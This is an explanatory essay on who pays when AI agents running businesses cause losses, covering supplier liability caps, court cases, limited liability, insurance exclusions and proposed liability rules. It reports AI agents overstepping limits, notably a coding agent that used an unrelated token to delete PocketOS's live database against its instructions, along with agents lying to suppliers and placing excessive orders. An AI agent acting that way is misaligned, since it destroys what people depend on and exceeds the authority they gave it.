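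The limits become more severe further up the chain. Suppose the software company has 1,000 such customers and pays the developer €1 million a year. A change to the model then causes every bakery to order €40,000 of useless boxes, for a total loss of €40 million. The software company owes at most €6 million and can recover at most €1 million from the developer. The bakeries bear €34 million, the software company €5 million and the developer €1 million.

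The 1,000 agents are unlikely to all fail this badly at once, but the example shows how the caps work. The developer, the only company that could have corrected the model, would pay 2.5% of the loss. It might pay nothing, because the software company would first have to show that the developer broke a promise, and the developer's terms offer the model "as is". The software company would owe its customers a full year's revenue and might not be able to pay.

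### The suppliers' case for caps

Anthropic's terms describe the limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain". The same model can help one customer buy €50 of bread and another a €500,000 oven, and the customer knows much better than the developer how much it could lose. The customer can also set a spending limit on the payment card. If suppliers paid for every loss, careful owners would pay higher fees to cover the losses of careless ones.

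The strength of this argument depends partly on how often agents fail. If one bakery in 200 lost €40,000 each year, full compensation would cost the software company an average of €200 per bakery, about 3% of the annual fee. The cap reduces that to €30. Most bakeries would probably pay another €170 a year for full cover. If one bakery in 20 had such a loss, full compensation would cost €2,000 per bakery, a third of the fee, and the software company would have much more reason to refuse it.

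The software supplier can use all its customers' records to estimate how often its agent makes expensive mistakes, while a customer such as a bakery sees only its own. A supplier that believes these mistakes are rare could offer a higher cap on its liability for a modest price. It may still hesitate because one change to a model could affect every customer in the same week.

Small businesses have little chance to negotiate these terms. Kelly Lawton-Abbott, a lawyer who advises startups, pointed out that when something goes wrong, "the founder is on the hook, not the tech provider", as Goldfisher reported in *Who's Left Holding the Bag When AI Agents Go Rogue?* She advises founders to read their suppliers' contracts to find out which liabilities they are taking on. That is sensible, but a founder who dislikes the clauses may find much the same ones in other suppliers' contracts.

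### When courts refuse to enforce the clauses

English courts can reject an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. They consider the parties' bargaining power and, for a cap, whether the supplier could have insured itself. In *St Albans v ICL*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1996, faulty software overstated a city's population and cost the council about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, but the courts refused to apply the cap, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance.

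Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the same court upheld a cap of roughly £105,000 against a claim of about £5.5 million. The customer was an experienced business that had negotiated the deal and used similar clauses with its own customers. A bakery that clicked "I agree" seems closer to the council's position, especially if the software company is insured.

The software company may not be able to use the same argument against the developer. Under Anthropic's terms, Irish law governs contracts with customers in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, and the reasonableness test often does not apply to contracts under foreign law. A British software company could therefore lose the protection of its own cap and still be bound by Anthropic's. German courts are stricter than English ones and generally refuse, even between businesses, to enforce standard terms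 that exclude liability for gross negligence.

For most other customers, Anthropic's terms apply Californian law, which does not let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate harm. In April 2025, the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to a case in which New England Country Foods alleged that its manufacturer, VanLaw, had tried to copy its barbecue sauce and take over its main customer. The court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. An AI supplier could therefore normally limit its liability for an agent's bad order. That might change if the supplier knew that an update had made its agents place enormous orders and hid this from customers.

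Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz adds that American courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice. The clauses also have no effect on regulators.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The next day, its founder, Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

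The agent searched for a token, a digital key that gives software access to an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. With one command, the agent deleted the database, and apparently its backups, in nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

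Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quoted both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Much of the disruption therefore came from the delay before they made contact. According to Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, the support ticket lapsed for more than 24 hours, which Cooper blamed on a support engineer's belief that colleagues were already handling the case.

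PocketOS and the rental companies bore the cost of the emergency work. Railway bore the cost of the recovery and changed its system to delay deletions by 48 hours. In its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway promises clearer choices when customers create tokens but does not mention compensation. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

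Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process did not make it obvious which to choose. A narrower token would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent did, so the lack of one may have mattered more than the agent's failure to follow its instructions.

If the suppliers' contracts resembled Anthropic's, PocketOS would have had a weak claim for money. The contracts would have excluded liability for lost data and lost business, and capped other liability at a year's fees, which for a coding tool would have covered little of the loss. Crane's best argument against Cursor might be that its documentation described guardrails that "can stop" commands that destroy live data. Cursor could answer that "can" does not promise the guardrails always will. The agent's written confession, which listed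 the rules it had broken, would not remove such a cap. PocketOS was also a supplier, and the rental companies' claims against it would depend on its own terms.

### Andon Labs as a supplier

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening the platform behind its own businesses to other people, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). On the platform, called Pion, a person sets the strategy and a managing agent gives tasks to other agents. Darth Sahara's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that these agents can use email, a telephone, a web browser and bank accounts. 유's *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집* (2026) reports that the company was still inviting business owners to join a waiting list in late November.

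Andon Labs is both operator and owner at its Stockholm café, but Pion separates the two roles. If an agent on Pion orders 6,000 napkins for someone else's café, that café's contract with Andon Labs determines whether it can recover anything from the company.

Andon Labs calls Pion a research preview. Suppliers commonly offer such products without warranties, as OpenAI does with its test services. Andon Labs has a fair argument for doing the same. It has published its agents' failures and acknowledged that its shop and café lose money, so a business that joins the preview has little reason to expect a safe investment.

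Andon Labs has watched agents run businesses for longer than almost any customer has, so the usual argument that the customer understands the risk better is weak here. Andon Labs also benefits from the failures. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) explains that the company wants to study many more kinds of business than it could run itself and learn where the models go wrong. A café that joins would lose some of its own stock to mistakes that contribute to that research.

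Andon Labs also accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. If a café owner's contract promises that monitoring and the monitor fails to stop an order for 6,000 napkins, the owner can at least argue that Andon Labs broke the contract. If monitoring is only one of the company's research aims, the owner probably has no claim.

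## What happens when the business cannot pay

A café that recovers little from its suppliers has to pay its customers, workers and wholesalers with its own money, and it may not have enough. The Stockholm café started with a little over $21,000 and Andon Market with $100,000. One customer with permanent kidney damage from food poisoning could claim more than either amount. Company law and insurance determine whether anyone else covers the shortfall.

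### Limited liability

The owner of an agent is often a limited company, which the law treats as separate from its shareholders. The shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If the company owes more than it has, its creditors bear the difference.

Suppose a café company has €20,000 and owes €200,000, most of it to a customer who fell seriously ill after the company's AI agent kept old sandwiches on sale. The company has no insurance, and the law gives its baristas' wages priority. Ignoring the liquidator's fees, the creditors would receive the following amounts.

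| Creditor | Owed | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Baristas | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Injured customer | €120,000 | €6,316 |
| Suppliers and landlord | €70,000 | €3,684 |

A shareholder who put €30,000 into the company has lost that money but owes nothing more. If a bank had security over the company's assets, it could often be repaid before the customer and the suppliers, who might then get nothing.

The usual defence of limited liability is that people would rarely invest in a business if they could lose their homes as a result. The rule is easier to justify when the business owes money to a wholesaler than when it owes a customer. A wholesaler can check the company's accounts, demand payment in advance or charge more for the risk, but someone buying a sandwich doesn't check the shop's accounts first.

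Agents could make the problem worse by making it cheap to run many small companies. A company that owned ten such cafés with €20,000 each could pay the whole €200,000, but if each café belonged to a separate company, one café's creditors could reach only its €20,000. Keeping ten sets of accounts used to take people a lot of work, which an agent can now do.

### When shareholders and directors have to pay

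Dividing a business in this way is usually legal. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. One of the cabs injured a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that the small amount of insurance and capital did not by itself make the owner personally liable. The pedestrian also needed to show, for example, that the owner treated the companies' money as his own.

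California courts have been more generous to victims. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. The California Supreme Court held that a director could be personally liable for such a company's debts, though the parents would have to prove the negligence again in their case against him. English courts rarely go this far. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court largely confined the exception to people who use a company to evade an obligation they already have. Underfunding an English café would not meet that test.

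Limited liability also doesn't protect people from claims over their own wrongs. A director who carelessly tells a barista to sell an old sandwich can often be sued personally by the customer. If the agent gives the instruction instead, the customer has to find some other mistake by the director, such as ignoring earlier warnings.

Banks and landlords often protect themselves by asking a director for a personal guarantee, which is a promise to pay if the company doesn't. Guarantees help creditors who have the bargaining power to demand them, which injured customers rarely have.

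Workers have more legal protection. In an American bankruptcy, each worker has priority for up to $17,150 of pay earned in the previous 180 days. Priority doesn't help if no money is left, so Sweden also has a state guarantee that pays wages up to a ceiling when an employer goes bankrupt. California lets workers claim some unpaid wages from an owner, director, officer or managing agent who caused the violation, but that person must be human. If an agent like Claudius had set an illegal wage without any director's involvement, the worker might have nobody to claim from.

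### Directors who leave management to an agent

An agent can do most of the work of running a café company, but company law does not let it replace the board. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a corporation's directors must be human and must manage the business or direct its management. Swedish companies also need human board members, and a British company needs at least one human director.

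Directors can still delegate a great deal. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the English courts held that directors who delegate must keep supervising and know enough about the business to do so. Under that rule, a director could leave daily bread orders to Mona but could not ignore the café's accounts for six months.

In the Delaware case *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued over a board's alleged neglect of an essential risk. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and the state's Supreme Court let the case proceed. A board that put an agent in charge of food safety and set up no reporting on the results would face a similar complaint.

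Such a lawsuit may not help the poisoned customer much. The shareholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness, and any damages go to the company. The customer benefits only if the company uses the money to pay its creditors.

Rules on failing companies protect creditors more directly. Under English law, a court can order directors to contribute money if they kept trading when they should have known that insolvency was unavoidable, unless they did everything they should have done to limit creditors' losses. Swedish directors must draw up a special balance sheet when they have reason to think the company has lost more than half its share capital. If they don't, they can become personally liable for debts that arise afterwards. The minimum share capital is only 25,000 kronor, or about $2,700, so an agent that over-orders supplies could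 use up half of it within days. Having left the books to the agent would be a weak excuse for a director who never checked them.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects duties like these to matter less as automation spreads. Once a machine makes the commercial decisions, a manager resembles a trustee who protects the company's property. But Fagan acknowledges that companies still keep managers who have discretion because nobody can foresee every change. The shop and café support that point, since people had to step in over eggs the kitchen couldn't cook and an attendance policy Luna had forgotten.

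### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow software to run a company that nobody owns. His argument uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules in an operating agreement. A person would set up an LLC as its only member and write an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The person would then transfer money to the company and resign as a member, leaving it with no members.

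Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as only a default rule, which the operating agreement can remove. The program would still not be a legal person, but it would control a company that is one and could therefore have a bank account, sign a lease and be sued.

Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects that legislators let a company go temporarily without members so that it could find a new one or close in an orderly way, and that courts would not read this as letting software run a company without members permanently. Delaware's statute is less accommodating, because an LLC without members there generally dissolves unless somebody becomes one. Banks are a practical obstacle too, because they usually want to identify the people behind an account. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, by contrast,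 thinks such companies are possible and considers them dangerous because criminals and terrorists could use them.

Creditors can sue the company and seize its assets, which they could not do with software that belongs to nobody. But no shareholder would have a reason to add money when the company ran short, and no director would fear personal liability. The founder might still be liable for setting up the company carelessly or for moving money out of creditors' reach.

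American states have mostly legislated on whether AI itself can be a legal person. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personality for AI. Bayern could reply that the legal person in his scheme is the company, so such a law doesn't clearly prevent the scheme. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would come closer to preventing it by barring AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

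Fagan considers what should happen if nobody can identify the owner. His example is a newsletter that software writes, sends and charges for, and that keeps running after the record of its ownership is lost. Fagan's main worry is tax, since an untaxed newsletter could undercut taxed competitors. If the software can be traced to a creator, or runs on a server that only one person uses, Fagan would generally treat that creator or user as the owner. If it runs in the cloud and is untraceable, he would give ownership to the first person to gain access and take control. If the software was worth too little to attract anyone, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

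That would give future victims somebody to sue, but it might not help people the software had already harmed. If a new owner had to take on the software's old debts, nobody would want software that owed €200,000. If not, earlier victims would get nothing from the new owner. A bounty large enough to cover the old claims might solve this, but taxpayers or donors would then be paying for the harm.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a startup whose human founder instructs a team of AI agents and then leaves them alone. Kolt notes that it would be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for the agents' actions. If the founder has put only a few thousand dollars into the company, a victim may depend entirely on its insurance for compensation.

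### What ordinary insurance covers

A café's insurance usually combines cover for its own property with cover for claims by other people. If the café has bought spoilage cover, the property part may pay for milk that goes off after a power cut or a fridge breakdown. It is less certain to pay if the agent turned the fridge off, because nothing broke. It would not pay for canned tomatoes that arrived undamaged.

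The liability part of an American policy, called commercial general liability, covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims over advertisements. So it would normally cover a claim by a poisoned customer, or by a rival that Mona had falsely accused of failing a hygiene inspection.

General liability insurance doesn't cover debts, such as a wholesaler's bill for 6,000 napkins. It also usually wouldn't cover a claim from a supplier that cut its price because the agent lied, since the supplier lost only money. Professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions, covers some financial losses, but mainly those that clients suffer because of the policyholder's professional services.

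Other policies may help with particular losses. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover a business interruption involving AI, such as when a logistics platform fails and disrupts supplies. But insurers wrote cyber policies mainly with outside attackers in mind. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers including Beazley and QBE are revising their wording, partly because it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker. An agent that deletes the records of the café it works for, using a password the café gave it, fits the traditional idea of an attack even less well.

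### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI, so they could cover a customer's injury whether a human or a program had made the mistake. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions that insurers can add to liability policies.

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the full wording. The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so the café would lose its cover for the rival's libel claim but keep it for the poisoned customer's claim. The third, CG 35 08 (ISO's *Exclusion*, 2025), applies to separate policies for products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property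 damage.

All three exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which fits any agent built on a language model. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an alert from an insurance broker, warns that the broadest exclusion may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. If Mona told a barista to keep selling old sandwiches and a customer fell ill, the insurer could refuse the claim for that reason. The café could reply that the illness arose out of bacteria and the barista's decision. American courts generally interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

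The same wording could remove much more cover from a café managed by an agent than from one that uses AI only to write advertisements. Suppose a customer slips on a floor that a barista mopped at opening time, following the agent's cleaning schedule. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. That would be a stretch, but an insurer could try the same argument after almost any accident in a business where nearly every task starts with a message from the agent.

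The number of businesses with these exclusions is unclear. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. His company, Testudo, sells AI insurance and would gain customers if they did. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but Joe Lam, who helped write them and works for ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said that a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell.

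The insurer Berkley has a still wider exclusion for insurance policies that protect directors and professional firms. Big “I” quotes it as applying to any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. Carrier Management adds that it reportedly extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI. Directors accused of failing to supervise an agent might therefore not be covered, even though they bought the insurance for such accusations.

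### Policies written for AI

Insurers have begun to sell some of the cover that the exclusions remove. In March 2026, HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. The policy pays to defend and settle other people's claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. HSB's website gives the example of an AI-powered cleaning robot that hits a customer.

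A café can't buy this policy directly. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* explains that other insurers add it to their own business policies, subject to regulators' approval. Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, reports that those insurers can approve limits of up to $100,000 themselves, which is slightly less than the failed café in the example owed its injured customer. The policy would not pay for useless stock, because it covers only claims by outsiders.

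Larger companies can get much more cover. Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies on behalf of insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, raised its maximum to $25 million per organisation in January. Its policy covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions and improper use of tools, including purely financial losses that a model's errors cause other people. It might therefore cover a claim from a supplier whom the agent misled about competitors' prices, though the insurer could dispute the claim if the café had wanted the agent to lie. Every policy comes with an independent certification of the AI system. Armilla's customers range from growing AI companies to the largest American corporations, so a single café is unlikely to be among them.

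Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes insurance that separates AI losses from cyber losses. The insurer Chaucer covers hacking, outages and failed technology services, while Armilla's policy covers harm from an agent's actions when there has been no cyber event. This could reduce arguments over which policy applies, at least when it is clear whether somebody hacked the agent.

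A policy that the insurer Cowbell launched in November 2026 comes closest to covering the losses at the shop and café. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), it covers both outsiders' claims and the business's own losses from an "AI Incident". Such incidents include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval or producing inaccurate output. The policy may pay for direct losses on transactions, for investigating what happened, and for computing bills run up by an agent stuck in a loop.

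In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent that handles invoices misreads which ones have been approved. It pays some twice and pays for cancelled orders. A supplier that received part of the money then goes into liquidation. The business could not recover that money from the supplier, but the policy might replace it.

The napkins would be harder to claim for, because the cover for transactions depends on manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. If Mona was free to order anything, it arguably broke no rule and exceeded no limit. A café that required approval for orders above $250 would have a better claim if its agent evaded the check. Setting clear limits may therefore improve an owner's cover and also make a loss less likely. When assessing an application, Cowbell also considers how much authority a business gives its agents, how closely it monitors them and what controls it applies.

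Bacudo gives no maximum payment. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means it doesn't go through the normal state licensing and approval process. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally don't pay its customers' claims.

Another approach is to insure the operator that supplies the agent. Fortune (2025) describes a startup called AIUC that tests agents by trying to make them invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and links the price of insurance to the results. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a policy based on AIUC's certification. This approach suits the operator, which can improve the agent for all its customers at once. However, the policy may cover only the operator's losses and not those of a café using the agent.

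### Why insurers find agents hard to price

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often a loss happens and how much it costs. Few businesses have used agents for long, so there are few claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 cafés for a year without a €40,000 loss. By a standard statistical rule, it can be about 95% confident that the annual risk for each café is below 3/300, or 1%. The fair price for covering that loss could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to €400 a year per café. Even that range assumes that the agents' behaviour stays the same, and a developer can change it overnight with an update.

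Incidents can also be hard to reconstruct. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, gives the example of an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. What the agent had done and why was not easy to establish. An insurer can use an agent's records only if the operator saved them. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, by insuranceintel, adds that it may be unclear which of several suppliers caused the failure. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's rights against those suppliers, but liability caps in their contracts would limit what it could recover.

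Another difficulty is that one model may run thousands of businesses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cafés, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €10,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, costing €100,000, or €100 per café. It would almost always be able to pay if it had enough money for 25 losses, which takes €150,000 in capital on top of the €100,000 in premiums. If keeping that capital available costs 8% a year, it adds €12 per café, for a total of €112.

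Now suppose all 1,000 cafés use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes every agent lose €10,000. The average annual loss is still €100,000, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes €10 million. It needs another €9.9 million in reserve, which costs €792,000 a year. The price per café rises from €112 to €892, although no café has become riskier.

The insurer could reduce this cost by covering cafés that use different models, capping its total payments for any one fault, or passing part of the risk to a reinsurer. A cap makes the policy cheaper, but a café could then receive the least when the same fault has hit many other businesses.

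### Posting a deposit

An owner could instead deposit money before its agent starts work, and people harmed by the agent could claim from that deposit. Nobody would have to estimate the risk precisely. If the owner gets the deposit back when nothing goes wrong, it also has a strong reason to supervise the agent, whereas insurance can make people less careful.

But deposits are an expensive way to cover rare, large losses. Suppose each of 1,000 cafés has an independent 1% chance a year of owing €200,000. Insurance would cost each café about €2,000 a year before the insurer's expenses. To guarantee full payment, each café would have to deposit €200,000, which at 8% would cost it €16,000 a year. The failed café in the earlier example had only €20,000, so it could not have made this deposit.

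A deposit of €5,000 would cost about €400 a year and cover many unpaid invoices. It could also cover the deductible on an insurance policy, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. The money would need to be legally separate from the café's other assets, or a liquidator might share it among all the creditors. But if the failed café had put its entire €20,000 into a deposit reserved for injured customers, the customer would have received €20,000 instead of €6,316, the suppliers would have received nothing, and the baristas might have lost their wages. To avoid that, the shareholders would have to fund the deposit with new money.

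*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents hold their own funds on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. A buyer's agent would place the payment in a smart contract, a program that releases the money once the seller proves it has done the work. This would protect a wholesaler from an agent that orders goods its owner can't afford. But a program can check a digital proof of delivery much more easily than it can decide whether a sandwich made somebody ill, so the injured customer would still need a court or an arbitrator.

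Xu accepts that a new agent has no assets for a creditor to seize and suggests that agents could stake their reputation instead. An agent that failed to pay would lose part of a public score based on its past work. That might discourage an owner that depended on the score from letting the agent default, but it wouldn't repay the creditor. Under Xu's proposal, agents also issue their own identities, so an owner whose agent had ruined its score might start again with a new agent.

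## Proposals for dividing losses between owners and developers

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how it changes behaviour. They consider a rule good if it minimises the combined cost of precautions and the losses that still happen. A rule that prevented every loss would fail this test if the precautions cost more than the losses they prevented.

Suppose an AI agent causes a shop expected losses of €2,000 a year. The owner can spend €300 a year checking the agent's work, which removes 60% of the losses. The developer can spend €200 per shop fixing the agent, which halves whatever losses remain. Here, "developer" means any supplier that could make the fix, including an operator.

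| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Owner's check | €300 | €800 | €1,100 |
| Developer's fix | €200 | €1,000 | €1,200 |
| Both | €500 | €400 | €900 |

The fix costs less than the check but prevents less loss on its own. Each is still worth adding when the other is already in place. If the owner already checks, for example, spending €200 on the fix cuts the remaining loss by €400.

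### Four rules for the same shop

If the owner bears every loss, the owner will check, because checking costs €300 and leaves €800 in losses, compared with €2,000 in losses without it. The developer has no reason to pay for the fix, so the total cost is €1,100. Today's supply contracts come close to this rule for a shop's own losses, since they exclude or cap most of what suppliers would otherwise owe.

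Under strict developer liability, the developer compensates the owner for every loss. The developer makes the fix, which reduces its costs from €2,000 to €1,200. The owner has no reason to spend €300 preventing losses that the developer pays for. The total cost is €1,200, which is higher than when the owner bears every loss.

This problem goes away if the developer has a defence when the owner failed to check. An owner who skipped the check would lose at least €1,000, so the owner spends €300 on checking. The developer then makes the fix, because the fix and the smaller remaining loss cost it €600 in total, while compensation without the fix would cost €800.

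Under a negligence rule, the developer pays for losses only if it failed to make the fix. It spends the €200 on the fix because leaving it out would cost at least €800. The owner bears the remaining loss, and checks because €300 plus €400 is less than €1,000.

| Rule | Owner pays | Developer pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner bears every loss | €1,100 | €0 | €1,100 |
| Strict developer liability | €0 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
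| Strict developer liability, with a defence if the owner failed to check | €300 | €600 | €900 |
| Developer negligence | €700 | €200 | €900 |

Negligence and strict liability with the defence both produce the lowest total, but the owner pays €400 more under negligence. The economic test cannot show which division is fairer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from the work of Steven Shavell, an economist who studies accident law. If several parties can each reduce a loss, any party that doesn't face liability will invest too little in preventing it. In the book's example, a person who approves an agent's last step faces liability, but the designer of the faulty memory component that caused the error does not. A café owner who approved one of Mona's repeated orders would be in a similar position to the person in the example.

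### Bargaining, evidence and money

The owner and the developer can improve on a bad rule by agreement. If the owner bears every loss, the fix would save the owner €400 a year and cost the developer €200. Both would gain if the developer made the fix and raised its fee by €300. A strictly liable developer could offer a discount to owners who prove that they check.

Bargaining also makes the choice between the two €900 rules matter less, because a developer that expects to pay €400 more per shop under strict liability can add €400 to its fee. The owner may still prefer strict liability, because a steady fee is easier to budget for than a rare, large loss.

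Herbosch doubts that such bargains will reliably produce the best result. Experiments have not adequately confirmed the theory, and an agent's unpredictability makes it hard for either side to know what it is agreeing to. An owner usually can't see whether the developer has made the fix. One café also couldn't buy the fix alone, because it would cost €200,000 (€200 for each of 1,000 shops) and save that café only €400.

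Customers and other outsiders can't bargain. If they bore the €2,000 loss and had no claim, the owner and the developer would both save money by taking no precautions. An agreement between the two companies would not help, because neither would gain from protecting outsiders.

The rules also depend on courts knowing who did what. Suppose the owner checks, but claimants can prove only one time in five that the fix was missing. A developer that left it out would expect to pay a fifth of €800, or €160, which is less than the fix costs. An essay in Noema similarly criticises American negligence law for requiring victims to prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm.

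Strict liability with a defence avoids that question, but courts must then decide whether the owner checked. If they wrongly blamed careful owners in more than half of all cases, the fix would save the developer less than €200, and the developer would stop making it.

A defendant with little money also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose the €2,000 expected loss comes from a 1% chance each year that a customer suffers €200,000 of harm, and the café has only €20,000. The café can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is €200 a year. The check would reduce this by €120 but cost €300, so the café would skip it even if the law made it liable for the full harm. The check would be worth paying for only if the café had at least €50,000 to lose.

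### Separate rules for owners and outsiders

Herbosch proposes treating people who chose to rely on an AI agent differently from people who did not. When a business loses its own money through an agent it chose, leaving the loss with the business gives it a reason to supervise the agent. If the business could also compare agents accurately, it would buy better ones, and developers would have to improve their products.

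However, AI systems are unpredictable, so even an honest developer can't tell a buyer everything that might go wrong. Herbosch would therefore make developers of complex systems strictly liable, but reduce the compensation if the buyer was careless. The more the developer had told the buyer, the more care the buyer would have to take. In the shop example, this rule comes close to strict liability with a defence.

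Outsiders could claim against both the owner and the developer. The developer would be strictly liable. The owner's liability would depend on what it knew about the agent and how it used the agent, although in simple cases with full information the standard could come close to strict liability. A café that knew its agent gave wrong answers about allergies would have to do more than one whose supplier had hidden the problem.

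Herbosch also argues that an agent that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still be the wrong one to use. Suppose that out of 10,000 allergy questions, baristas get ten wrong, an old agent gets five wrong and a new agent gets one wrong. An owner who kept the old agent when the new one was readily available might be negligent. This standard encourages improvement, but small businesses would need time to switch. A new version may also be worse at something else, as the changes in Claude's honesty towards suppliers showed.

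The distinction between choosing and not choosing is less clear in practice. A bakery chooses its agent but can't read most of the instructions or negotiate the contract. A barista knows that the manager is an AI but may need the job. Herbosch could reply that the proposal doesn't need a sharp distinction because it measures how much each person knew and could control. That is a good answer for a serious injury, but for €300 of useless tomatoes, investigating what the owner knew could cost more than the loss. A fixed rule, such as a refund for any order above an agreed limit, would suit small claims better.

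A harder problem is deciding which of the owner's losses the developer should cover. A developer that had to compensate a café for every product that sold badly would be insuring the café against ordinary business risk. Strict liability would be easier to defend if it covered only identifiable failures, such as duplicate orders or purchases above a limit.

Herbosch adds that full liability could discourage useful AI, because some of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it, such as future patients whom a medical system might help. Herbosch therefore suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm. This argument is weaker for shops, because most of the benefit of cheaper ordering goes to the owner, its customers and the companies that sell the agent, and they can pay for it through prices. Experiments whose failures are published are a partial exception,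 since other businesses can learn from them.

### Strict liability for whoever controls the agent

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) proposes extending the employer's rule to AI. Lior argues that an agent's principal, the person or company that controls it, should pay even when not at fault, because the agent can't pay a claim itself.

The owner, the operator and the developer could each be a principal. A court would look at how involved each was, how closely each supervised the agent and how much each could direct it. Lior gives the example of a shopping centre's security robot that runs over a small child. If the centre owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it, the centre is probably the only principal. If the robot's designer already knew of the fault and had not updated the software, the designer should share the liability. If somebody had hacked the robot, the designer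 would usually be a better choice than the centre, which could have done little to prevent the attack.

An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted for purely personal reasons. Lior would not allow this defence for an AI agent, because an agent has no personal life outside its task. Under this rule, Andon Labs could not argue that Mona was acting for personal reasons when it used employees' names in emails to the licensing department.

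Under Lior's rule, if several principals controlled the agent, each would be liable to the victim for the full amount. Suppose a court awards a customer €100,000 and finds the café 60% responsible and the developer 40%, but the café has only €20,000. If each owed only its own share, the customer would receive €60,000, with €20,000 from the café and €40,000 from the developer. Under Lior's rule, the developer would have to pay €80,000, and the customer would receive the full €100,000.

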